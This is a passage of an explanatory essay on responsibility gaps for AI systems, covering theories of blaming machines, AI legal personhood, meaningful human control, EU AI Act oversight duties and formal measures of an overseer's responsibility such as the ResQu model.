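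Jiang and Naumov also show that checking a procedure for gaps is complete for the complexity class Π₃, because one has to determine whether, for every combination of choices, some agent had an action that would have worked against every later choice. There is therefore no efficient general method unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete, one level easier, and so, surprisingly, is checking for both at once. If we allow responsibility up to order d, checking for gaps is Π₂ₔ₊₁-complete, so it gets harder as d rises. A hospital with four yes-or-no approvals can still check all sixteen combinations by hand.

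The definition is a bigger limitation than the complexity. Jiang and Naumov describe a man who braked at a yellow light and was hit from behind by a lorry. He could have prevented the collision by driving on, but the lorry driver could not have prevented it by braking, so under the definition the man alone is responsible. Few people would blame him for obeying the law. The definition holds responsible whoever could have prevented a harm, regardless of what they knew or whether they did anything wrong. Jiang and Naumov take it from Frankfurt's principle that a person is responsible only if he could have done otherwise, but Frankfurt stated that principle to argue against it.

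The clemency gap also looks smaller if we use "responsible" less strictly. The board's refusal ensured the prisoner's death, and most people would hold it responsible for that without needing a second order. AI agents also don't fit the assumptions very well, since they act many times, often at the same time as other agents and people.

A further problem is that the theorem guarantees only that somebody or something is responsible, and if it is a machine, we may not be able to sensibly blame it. Suppose a hospital can have either a program or a tired doctor read a scan, and both sometimes miss tumours. The hospital chooses the program, which misses one. The hospital could not have guaranteed a correct reading, since the doctor might have missed the tumour too. The program could have, by reading the scan correctly, so on this definition the program alone is responsible.

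### Blaming the machine

List sees no reason in principle why software could not meet the same three conditions as a firm, and he describes firms as AI systems made of people. The comparison is imperfect because a firm can respond to moral reasons through its members, and a program has no members. List thinks a program could respond to them in some other way. Language-model agents can now discuss moral reasons far better than the systems of 2021 could, but the reason an agent gives for an action may not be what caused it.

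List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take over full responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that requiring "moral" AI is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that transferring responsibility to a group can plausibly fill a gap only if there is an independent reason to hold that group responsible. This second argument resembles Kiener's objection to the general who signs a blank check.

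In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders set a lower standard, arguing that a program can be a moral agent without having a mind if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting and can adapt the rules by which it does so. Such a program can be the source of good or evil, and people may repair, disconnect or delete it if it does harm. But Floridi and Sanders did not think it could be responsible in the sense that makes blame appropriate, so counting it as a moral agent does not provide something to blame when no person is to blame.

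The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* goes further and defends punishing machines. Guilt in humans is partly a way of correcting errors, because criticism leads people to revise how they see a situation. A robot that works among people would need something similar, which the essay calls "machine guilt". This internal state represents that an action was wrong and how serious the wrong was, and causes the robot to revise its assessment of similar actions. If soldiers blamed a robot for attacking people who had surrendered, the blame would lead it to act differently next time. The robot would not need to feel pain or understand morality outside its own work.

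Sparrow's objection, that nothing can be punished unless it can suffer, therefore depends on what punishment is for. If punishment is meant to make wrongdoers behave better, a robot that reliably improves after criticism may be a better subject for it than many humans. If it is meant to give wrongdoers what they deserve, a robot that feels nothing does not seem to receive anything, and the relatives of the dead soldiers would probably not regard a change in its software as punishment.

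Current AI agents also fit the proposal poorly because criticising an agent with frozen weights has no lasting effect unless the developer retrains the model or the agent saves a note. Such a correction may work very well, but it is hard to distinguish from ordinary maintenance, and a developer that neglects it is at fault just as it would be for neglecting any other maintenance.

People may nevertheless want to blame robots. Danaher predicted that they would not, because robots do not seem to deserve it. The Gradient cites a 2012 experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a game of finding objects and insisted that players had found only five, however many they had really found. Experimenters secretly controlled the robot, but 71% of players thought it was operating on its own. Afterwards, 65% said Robovie was at least somewhat accountable, while nobody said this of a vending machine.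 This is some evidence against Danaher's prediction, but it does not show that Robovie deserved blame. A manufacturer might also welcome customers being angry with the robot instead of the company.

### A legal person with nothing to lose

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society grants because doing so is useful. They set aside whether a machine deserves anything, and they think societies can grant some of these rights and responsibilities without the others. An AI agent might be able to make contracts and face sanctions without having a vote or being conscious. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious.

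Their main example of a useful bundle comes from maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so courts allow victims to sue the ship itself. If the owner does not appear and pay, the court can have the ship sold. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. A court that recognised the agent as a legal person could seize its money or "arrest" its software.

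This would give the victim someone to sue, but it leaves open whether anyone is to blame. Leibo and colleagues would probably reject the distinction between liability and blame, since they regard both moral and legal personhood as statuses that communities confer. But if a community gave an agent a legal duty to pay, that alone would not give its members any reason to resent the agent.

The proposal is riskier when the agent has an owner. In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring a legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. A firm could give its trading agent this status and €10,000, and keep the profits. If the agent then caused €2 million in losses, victims who could claim only from the agent would recover 0.5% of that amount. List warns that firms could delegate risky decisions to AI systems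 and then use them to avoid responsibility, and he would require the systems to have assets, guarantees or insurance. Adequate insurance would compensate the victims, but the firm could buy the same policy without making the agent a legal person.

The comparison with ships also fails because software costs almost nothing to copy. A shipowner who stays away from court loses a ship that is expensive to replace. But if a court seizes a trading agent that has spent its money, the owner can start another copy the same afternoon.

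## Matching responsibility to control

Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic program that gives verdicts without reasons, and allows doctors one minute per patient to check them. When the program makes a mistake, philosophers can argue about whether the doctor, the manager or the developer is to blame. An engineer might answer that the hospital should never have set up the work this way. She sees a responsibility gap as a design fault, which people can prevent by building machines, and the jobs around them, so that somebody can always answer for what happens. She disagrees with both camps described in *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), the "fatalists" such as Matthias, who think nobody can close the gap, and the "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope with it.

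Such a design should secure what is usually called meaningful human control. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), a campaign group introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons, and within a year it was central to United Nations discussions of autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu add that the term still has no generally accepted definition. Because it is left undefined, almost everybody can support it.

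### Tracking and tracing

The most influential attempt to define meaningful human control comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on lacks such control, despite being present and making a causal difference. Someone who can steer a system but has no idea what it can do also lacks it.

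Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their own account on guidance control, Fischer and Ravizza's idea that people are responsible for an action if it comes from their own decision-making mechanism and that mechanism responds to reasons. They extend the mechanism, which Fischer and Ravizza located inside one person's head, to include machines. If a commander acts through a drone, the drone's software is part of the mechanism that leads to the attack, so the two conditions apply to the commander, the drone and everyone else involved, taken together.

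The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the term "tracking" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which they illustrate with a tennis match. A viewer leaves the room during a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal. Rain stops play, and the BBC shows the end of last year's final, in which Federer beat Nadal. She comes back, sees Federer serving on match point, concludes that he has won this year's title and switches off. The match later resumes and Federer wins. Her belief is true, but she doesn't know that he won, because she would have believed it even if he had lost.

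Software can be right in the same accidental way. Researchers trained a program to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, and it did well, but it relied on the background. Most of the wolves stood in snow, so the program would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. A weapon that used similar cues to distinguish soldiers from civilians might pass every test and still not be under meaningful control. Meaningful control requires the weapon to get the facts right in new situations and to act on them as the relevant people's moral reasons require.

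The tracing condition adapts the requirement that the mechanism be a person's own. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, people make a mechanism their own by recognising that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly react to them for those effects. For example, someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. For a machine to meet the condition, at least one person involved in its design or use must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the machine can do and that others may legitimately hold that person responsible for what it does.

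The same person must understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for dealing with them. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits well but assume that dealing with them is the commanders' job. The commanders accept that job but, for lack of training, overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that this is arguably a responsibility gap, although nobody intended any misuse. A critic could reply that the programmers should have checked what the commanders knew, and are to blame if they did not. Even so, the condition is useful, because an army can discover this fault and correct it before the weapon kills anyone.

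Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons a system should track. The reasons may be a designer's or a legislator's and need not be the user's. A self-driving car, for example, ought to follow the traffic laws even if its owner interprets them differently. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as the central question for AI agents, and points out that a system can track someone's immediate plans ("proximal" reasons) perfectly while failing to track more general aims and values ("distal" reasons). A car that speeds because its passenger is late tracks the passenger's plan but fails to track the more general aim of road safety.

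The reasons can also be bad. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, and it does what she wants, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as under meaningful human control. She is plainly to blame, so there is no responsibility gap. Their conditions are meant to ensure that someone is responsible, and don't require that person to act well.

In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, both conditions concern the same person. When they are spread across several people, guidance control can be lost. For example, a car could track the reasons of legislators while only an engineer understands it. The car would then meet both conditions, yet neither the legislators nor the engineer would have guidance control over a particular crash. This does not contradict Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who call the conditions necessary but do not claim that they are sufficient.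 It does mean that a designer could satisfy both conditions and still leave a responsibility gap.

### Four properties

Tracking and tracing are also too abstract to use directly in designing a system. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) turned them into four properties that engineers and managers can work on.

1. The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", which sets out the situations in which it ought to operate as well as those in which it can. (A hammer can serve as a weapon, but nobody ought to use it as one.)
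2. The people and the AI have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits. A car becomes dangerous if the driver thinks the software is in control while the software treats the driver as in control.
3. The responsibility that anyone attributes to a person "should be commensurate with that human's ability and authority to control the system".
4. Explicit links connect what the AI does to the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility, so that an investigator can start from any outcome and find the human decisions behind it.

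Each property comes in degrees. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think that a system needs at least some degree of all four to be under meaningful human control, but that having all four might not be enough.

The third property is the commensurate-control principle. In this principle, ability covers skill, information, tools and time, and authority is what a person's role permits. This distinction is close to the one between override ability and override authority, but it is broader because it applies to designers and managers as well as to the person monitoring the system.

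### The double bind

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues took the principle from engineering. About ten years earlier, Frank Flemisch and other engineers who worked on automated vehicles had argued that ability, authority, control and responsibility should stand in consistent relations to one another. Nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

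The signs show which of the three should limit which. They are not meant as arithmetic, since there is no unit for measuring authority.

An older worry in accident research, the responsibility-authority double bind, lay behind this. A worker who must answer for a result but lacks the authority to bring it about must either exceed her authority or take the blame for not acting. Flemisch and colleagues added ability, because authority is no help to someone who lacks the skill or time to use it. In their extreme case, a machine does all of the controlling while the human keeps all of the responsibility.

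The engineers applied the ordering to experimental cars. When the software was about to reach its limits, it prompted the driver to take over, but kept control until it had evidence that the driver was ready, such as hands on the wheel or pressure on a pedal. If the driver did not respond, the car brought itself to a safe stop. In an emergency too sudden for a human to react to, the software could brake by itself. The driver could overrule it even then, when he was least able to judge. The engineers knew that this broke their own rule, but kept it because the law required that drivers always be able to override the car.

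The ordering gives the right result for the bank supervisor who has two seconds to decide whether to release a customer's blocked payment. She has more authority than ability, so the fault lies in the design of her job. It gives the wrong result for the clerk who can see the mistake but is not allowed to correct it. Because she has no authority, the ordering assigns her no responsibility, which rules out the view that she should break the rule when the payment is urgent enough.

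### A car and a job interview

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use two imaginary systems as examples. The first is a car that can complete a whole trip by itself in normal conditions, and its manufacturer advertises this. The driver may take her hands off the wheel, but she must watch the road constantly and take over when the car alerts her with a message and a loud alarm. The car does not check whether she is paying attention.

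The driver has the authority to brake, steer or take over at any moment, but she may lack the ability. After an hour with nothing to do, she may have lost track of the traffic around her, and after a year her driving may be worse. If the alarm sounds at the last second, she has no time to act on it. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) cites research in which drivers needed between 2 and 26 seconds to take over. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 55 metres in 2 seconds and over 700 metres in 26. Calvert and colleagues observe that responsibility assigned in name may be unreasonable in practice.

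Suppose the alarm sounds three seconds before a crash and the driver reacts too late. Under the commensurate-control principle, she deserves little of the blame if she was watching the road as well as people generally can. The manufacturer deserves more, because it decided when the alarm would sound, left out any check on the driver's attention and encouraged her to rely on the car. If she was watching a film, her share is larger, because she gave up an ability she could have kept.

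The second system selects job applicants. Candidates record answers to set questions on video, and software scores them for traits such as creativity and conscientiousness from their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. It learned to do this from interviews with the firm's current employees and their annual evaluations. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists the candidates who pass. Nobody gets an explanation of the scores, and candidates don't see theirs. The employer likes the system because it reduces the need for screening staff, and hopes it will also make the company more diverse.

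That hope is a moral reason, and the system may well fail to track it. Software that learns what a good employee looks like from the current staff could score candidates higher for resembling them, much as the other program learned to look for snow. The employer would struggle to notice, because it sees only the scores and not the reasons for them.

The manager who makes the final choice has full authority over whom to hire. But if she only signs off on the software's recommendations, she has little ability to correct them, and even less ability to correct its rejections, because she never sees the rejected candidates' names. It would be unfair to hold her responsible for a good candidate whom the software screened out. The employer had more control, because it set the pass mark and chose to buy a system that gives no explanations.

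The manager's lack of control would be easier to fix than the driver's. No training will make a bored driver reliably alert within two seconds. But a job application can wait a few days, so the manager could read the software's reasons for each score, if it gave any, and interview some of the people it rejected. Her lack of control comes almost entirely from her employer's choices.

### Articles 14 and 26

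The European Union's AI Act has a legal counterpart to the principle, requiring that overseers have control. Under Article 14, developers must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets its overseers understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the power to intervene is not absolute.

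According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use the system (deployers) must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The developer therefore provides the tools for oversight, and the deployer provides skilled people with the authority to use them. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions time for review. An overseer given two seconds per case could argue that this is not the effective oversight Article 14 calls for, or that "support" includes enough time to think. The deployer could reply that Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own resources.

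Article 14 uses the word "commensurate" to require that oversight measures suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Neither article requires an overseer's blame or liability to match her control. The articles also do not specify whether the hiring manager has an excuse if her employer breaks the law by giving her no real power to check the scores.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for hiring systems, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them, the National Law Review reports. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include filtering job applications, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the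 amended Act, shows that the rules will cover a system already in use when they start only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 whether or not their systems change.

These articles do less in the case of the automated car than in the case of the job applicants. Motor vehicles have their own safety legislation, and the Act requires only that the requirements in Article 14 "be taken into account" when regulators write new rules under that legislation. This provision does not mention the part of the Act that contains Article 26.

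### Raising control or lowering blame

If the hiring manager has more responsibility than control, her employer can either give her more control, by providing explanations and time, or stop holding her responsible for the rejections. Both options satisfy the principle equally.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues state their third property in two versions with different implications. The version about commensurate responsibility concerns how much responsibility we attribute to people, so excusing the manager would satisfy it. In the other, they say that the relevant people should have ability and authority "so that humans can act upon their responsibility". This version favours giving the manager more control, and it fits their view that people should not be there merely to take the blame when something goes wrong.

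*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a work on running AI programs that write software, offers two practical remedies when someone's responsibility exceeds their control. The organisation can give that person's role the missing authority, access, tools and time, or it can move the responsibility to a role that already has them. Leaving the person nominally responsible without making either change "preserves the gap by design". Moving responsibility is better than just reducing it, because someone still has to be accountable.

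Whether to repair a role or move the responsibility seems to depend on who could actually prevent the harm, and how easily. The manager's role can be repaired fairly easily. The driver's may be impossible to repair, so the responsibility should move to the manufacturer. More human control can also be dangerous. Airliners have systems that make them swerve when another aircraft comes too close, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that pilots normally defer to these systems in split-second emergencies, although they can override them. If pilots had to approve every swerve, they would have more control and more responsibility, but there would probably be more collisions.

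Defenders can fairly say that they never meant the principle to settle such questions alone. Safety, cost and fairness to the people affected belong in the first property, where designers decide what the system ought to do. This is a good reply for a designer but less help to a court or a victim, because after an accident it is too late to give the driver ten more seconds, and the only cure left is to reduce her responsibility. Under the principle, she should be blamed less if she lacked control, but the responsibility can move to the manufacturer only if the manufacturer had the control she lacked.

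### Giving control away

If responsibility falls as control falls, people have a motive to give up control. An employer that buys a hiring system without explanations is less able to detect unfair scores than one that pays extra for explanations. It would be perverse for the first employer to be less responsible for unfair scores as a result.

The best reply is that people control whether they give control away. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a pilot. Before he takes charge of an aircraft, he is supposed to check, or have others check, that its systems will let him do what he ought to do. If he neglects this and later cannot avoid a collision, he may be responsible because he failed to check. Designers have a matching duty to make such checks possible. The employer is in much the same position as the pilot, since it could have asked how the scores worked before it signed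 the contract. Its responsibility is derivative and should match the control it had when it signed.

The reply works well where there was such a day, but control can also be lost gradually. A firm might have six screeners who reread every application that its software rejects. They rarely find anything wrong, so each year the firm moves one of them to other work, and the rest read a little faster. After six years nobody is reading the rejections, though nobody decided to stop the checks. Each manager made a small saving that looked reasonable, so it is hard to find a choice bad enough to justify blaming the manager who made it for everything the software does in the seventh year.

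A defender can answer that the managers had a continuing duty to keep enough control and should have noticed they were losing it. This is plausible, and it resembles how the knowledge condition treats people who should have known something. But it changes the principle, because responsibility now has to match the control that people had or ought to have had. We can't determine how much control they ought to have had by examining what they could do, so we need a separate view about how much a role requires. Some people will say that an employer should be able to explain every rejection, while others will be satisfied if the software is fairer than the screeners were.

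Authority raises the same difficulty in a simpler form, because an organisation can withhold it by making a rule. If the bank forbids its clerks to release payments, it takes away their responsibility under the ordering, however much they can see. The defenders can easily answer that responsibility passes to whoever wrote the rule, so the bank gains nothing by the ban as long as people remember to hold that person responsible.

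### Control that nobody answers for

Even a perfect match between each person's responsibility and control can leave nobody responsible for some of the harm. Suppose investigators could measure control over a crash in percentages, as some researchers have tried to do. They assign 20% to the driver, 50% to the manufacturer, and the remaining 30% to the software, which reacted to an unusual reflection in a way nobody could have predicted. If responsibility has to match control, nobody is responsible for the software's 30%.

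The difficulty arises because, according to Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, people and AI agents can both have ability and authority, but only people can have responsibility. So when a person hands some control to a machine, the responsibility cannot go with it. The ordering permits this because it sets only an upper limit on people's responsibility, and it would hold even if nobody had any.

A defender of the principle could reply that responsibility is not a fixed total to be divided into percentages, as Kiener argues, following Zimmerman. Each person's responsibility would then depend on how much control that person had. A manufacturer that could easily have prevented the crash might be fully responsible for it, even if the driver and the software contributed too. This reply avoids the problem of assigning percentages but doesn't resolve cases in which everyone had only slight control.

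Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues can also reply with their fourth property, which requires the machine's control to lead back to human decisions. The software controlled the car because the manufacturer let it, and on this view the manufacturer should have known that it would have to answer for the result. As with any derivative responsibility, whether the manufacturer is also to blame depends on whether letting the software drive was a bad decision. If the manufacturer tested the car thoroughly and the reflection was a freak event, it may owe the victims only an explanation.

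If responsibility gaps are design faults, the most fitting response is for designers to look for unassigned responsibility before anyone uses the system. If they find situations that neither the driver nor the manufacturer can control well enough, they can keep the car out of them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explicitly allow for not using an AI agent at all in some contexts, but they admit that they cannot say in general how much control is sufficient. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest the less drastic measure of giving a separate lane to a car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists. This is easier on a motorway than in a city centre. It does not increase anyone's skill or authority, but it reduces the number of situations in which anyone would need them.

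## Measuring one person's control over a shared decision

Under the commensurate-control principle, a person's responsibility should match her control, so applying it requires a way to measure control. Computer scientists and engineers have proposed several measures, and two of the best known can give opposite results. If an overseer is allowed to reverse any decision a machine makes, one measure can make her completely responsible for every decision, while the other gives her a score close to zero. Both measure causal responsibility, meaning how much she contributed to what happened, not blame.

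### Votes and vetoes

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, begin with an election. If Mr B beats Mr G by 6 votes to 5, each of Mr B's supporters could have changed the result by voting the other way. If he wins 11–0, none of them could have, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote contributed. Chockler and Halpern therefore count how many other things would have had to be different before one person's act became decisive. If the smallest such number is N, that person's degree of responsibility is

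1/(N + 1).

In the 6–5 election, N is 0, so each of the six winning voters scores 1. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have had to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter scores 1/6. People who voted for the loser score 0. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility.

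The scores need not add up to one. They total 6 in the close election and 11/6 in the other. Suppose a bank sends a large payment only if three reviewers approve it. All three approve, and the money goes to a thief. Any one of them could have stopped the payment, so each scores 1 and the total is 3. This seems right for a measure of control, because one reviewer's veto is no weaker when the other two also have one. If two approvals had been enough, a single refusal would have changed nothing, and each reviewer would score 1/2.

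*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) takes the opposite approach and divides a group's blame into individual shares that add up to the whole. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing joint gains. If the total blame is 1, each of the three reviewers gets a third. If the bank hires seven more reviewers with the same veto, each gets a tenth, even though each can stop a payment as easily as before. Dividing a total makes sense for compensation, since the customer has lost a fixed sum, but it makes less sense for blame, since the bank could reduce each reviewer's share by hiring more of them.

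The Shapley value reflects a difference that 1/(N + 1) misses. Suppose the manager and at least one of two engineers must object to stop a software release, and nobody objects. Under 1/(N + 1), all three score 1/2, because each needed one other person to object as well. Yet the release could not have been stopped without the manager, while either engineer could have replaced the other. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes this criticism with a similar three-player case. The Shapley value considers every order in which the three might object and calculates how often each person's objection is the one that stops the release, which gives the manager 2/3 and each engineer 1/6.

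Vetoes are also limited because they let a person prevent an outcome but not bring it about. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, describe the procedure for launching Minuteman II nuclear missiles. The President has to give the order, and then two officers have to turn their keys at the same moment. By their definition, all three are responsible for a launch because each could have prevented it. If the country is under attack and the President gives no order, nobody is responsible for the failure to respond, because nobody could have guaranteed a launch. They prove that, when everyone knows what has happened so far, a procedure avoids such gaps only if every possible course of events includes a moment when one person could have settled the outcome either way. Giving more people a veto over an AI system therefore makes more people responsible for what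 it does, but there may still be nobody responsible for what it fails to do.

The 1/(N + 1) measure is less strict here. If the President orders the launch and both officers refuse, each officer scores 1/2 for the missiles not being launched.

### Knowing when to intervene

The bank supervisor who has two seconds to release a blocked payment scores 1 for every block if she has time to press the button, even though she has no time to find out whether she should. Gaube and colleagues point out that an overseer needs understanding as well as causal influence, but the score covers only the influence. A faulty sensor can also score 1, and Chockler and Halpern recommend the measure to engineers for finding components whose failure would be critical.

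In 2017 officials in Northumberland, England, settled a tied council election by drawing straws. The losing candidate could have drawn the other straw, but it would be silly to hold him responsible for losing. Naumov and Tao therefore add that, to be responsible, a person must have known how to prevent the outcome. An overseer with no time to read the file is in much the same position, because one of her two buttons is the right one and she can't tell which.

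Chockler and Halpern account for what a person knew with a second measure, the "degree of blame", which is the degree of responsibility the person should have expected to have before acting. In one example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The man with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

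Suppose the bank's software is wrong once in 100 cases and the supervisor has no information of her own. If she lets a block stand, there is a 1% chance that she will be decisive for a mistake, so her degree of blame is 0.01. If she had two minutes and the file would have made the mistake obvious, we can base the calculation on what she should have known, and her degree of blame rises to nearly 1. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor in this position, who prescribes a drug without knowing its well-documented side effects. A lawyer would urge the court to use the beliefs the doctor ought to have had. The measure can therefore quantify the knowledge condition, but only after somebody has decided how much the person ought to have known.

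Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternatives, which they think moral responsibility requires. The supervisor's alternative matters a great deal here, because if she had released the payment without reading the file, the chance of a mistake would have been 99%.

### The ResQu model

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, object that 1/(N + 1) applies only after the event, when everyone's actions are known. An engineer designing a control room needs to estimate in advance how much the operator will contribute on average, even though neither people nor machines are fully predictable.

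Their model uses entropy, which is a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, the most that anything with two possible results can have. A result that is 99% certain has about 0.08 bits, and a result that is completely certain has none. In symbols, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), where p(z) is the probability of each possible result. Douer and Meyer define human responsibility as

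Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z).

Z is the action finally taken. The Ys describe the machine: Y₁ to Yₘ are its sensor readings, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it selects. The numerator is the uncertainty about Z that remains once all the Ys are known, and the denominator is the total uncertainty about Z. In the model, this remaining uncertainty counts as the human's contribution. A score of 0 means the machine's variables completely determine the action, and a score of 1 means the action is independent of them.

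Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. The operator makes the final decision and can call off an attack or order one on an object the machine classified as a non-target. They assume that she is rational, knows how accurate the machine is and has some information of her own. The better the machine is than the operator at telling targets from other objects, the more she should defer to it. If it is more than twice as good, her score falls below 20%, and if it is more than three times as good, the score is close to zero. They conclude that human responsibility is often low even when designers leave major functions to the human.

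When time is not a factor, her score is the same whether an attack needs her approval or goes ahead unless she stops it. Governments that promise to keep "a human in the loop" usually treat this distinction as important. Her score rises when she disagrees with the designers about which mistakes are worse, because she has a reason to distrust advice based on priorities she does not share. With a machine three times as good as she is, a large disagreement can raise her score from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

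These predictions describe an ideal operator. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) compared them with the behaviour of 60 students in Tel Aviv, who played quality inspectors in a factory. Each student judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, guided by a machine's red or green light. Half the students had rectangles that were hard to tell apart, and every student worked with both a poor machine and a good one.

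| Student's own accuracy | Machine's accuracy | Predicted score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

In a second experiment, 30 students with hard rectangles used a good machine set so cautiously that about half its red lights were false alarms. The model predicted a score of 73%, and they scored 85%. Across all six conditions in the two experiments, predicted and measured scores correlated at 0.98.

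That correlation shows that the model ranked the conditions almost perfectly, but it doesn't reflect a large error in the model's predictions. Students with low accuracy and a good machine had nearly four times the predicted influence because they overestimated their own judgement. This extra influence, which the measure counts as responsibility, mostly made the results worse, and the students would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light.

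### Overseers of a machine that is right 99% of the time

A simple test shows how much a person's influence over decisions can differ from the quality of their judgement. A machine recommends whether a bank should approve or refuse each loan application. Half the applications deserve approval, and the machine is right 99% of the time, both for those and for the rest. An overseer sees each recommendation and makes the final decision. As in Douer and Meyer's weapon example, the recommendation is the only machine variable that matters.

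One overseer is flawless and corrects every error. Another is careless and departs from the advice at random in 1% of cases, perhaps because she clicks the wrong button. A third ignores the advice and tosses a coin. For all three, approvals and refusals are equally common, so the total uncertainty is one bit. With either of the first two, someone who knows the recommendation can be 99% sure of the final decision. The uncertainty left is therefore

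−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits,

and both overseers score about 0.08. The recommendation gives no clue to the result of a coin toss, so the third overseer scores 1. The table gives the average results for 10,000 applications, on which the machine alone would make 100 mistakes.

| Overseer | Departures from advice | Final mistakes | ResQu score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 100 | 0 | 0.08 |
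| Careless | 100 | 198 | 0.08 |
| Coin-flipper | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 |

The careless overseer departs from the machine's advice at random, correcting one of its mistakes and adding 99 new ones. On average, she has exactly as much influence as her flawless colleague, who eliminates the machine's mistakes, yet she nearly doubles them. An overseer who always did the opposite of what the machine advised would get 9,900 decisions wrong and would score 0, because her decisions would be perfectly predictable from the advice.

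Douer and Meyer could fairly answer that the model is about causal responsibility and that they apply it to rational operators, who don't decide by tossing a coin. But the flawless overseer is rational too. Her low score of 0.08 might suggest that the bank could do without her, even though she prevents every mistake the machine would make. If the machine were reading scans for tumours, an overseer with the same score might save a hundred patients' lives.

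The score also does not show who can override the machine. All these overseers can reverse any recommendation, so each of them scores 1 for every final decision on Chockler and Halpern's measure. If the machine never makes a mistake, an overseer who checks every case carefully and always agrees with it scores 0 on the ResQu model, but so does one who is asleep or one whose override button is disconnected. The first has what Fischer calls guidance control over her approvals, the second may be to blame for falling asleep, and the third has a good excuse for anything that goes wrong. A low score is therefore a reason to look at how an organisation has set up an overseer's job, but it does not by itself excuse the overseer.

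### One mistake in a dairy

Douer and Meyer state that their scores are averages and do not evaluate a person's responsibility for a single past event. An Israeli cheese factory studied in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) shows why this matters, although the paper draws a different lesson. An alert there tells the control-room operator that a milk container is empty and needs flushing with detergent, and about 99.975% of these alerts are correct. Walking over to check an empty container delays production at a cost of 750 shekels, and flushing a container that still has milk in it costs about 5,040. Even an operator who suspects a false alarm will lose less money, on average, by obeying the alert, so an ideal operator always obeys and has a ResQu score of 0.

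The researchers then described a case to five of the factory's staff. An operator obeys a false alert during a busy shift and ruins 2,000 litres of milk. The shift manager, who was out of the room, had filled that container only half an hour earlier. The shift supervisor thought the operator was fully responsible because he could have called and asked. Douer and colleagues treat such answers, which they call anecdotal, as a sign that observers blame operators too much. (How people in general assign blame to overseers is a separate question, with a larger body of evidence.)

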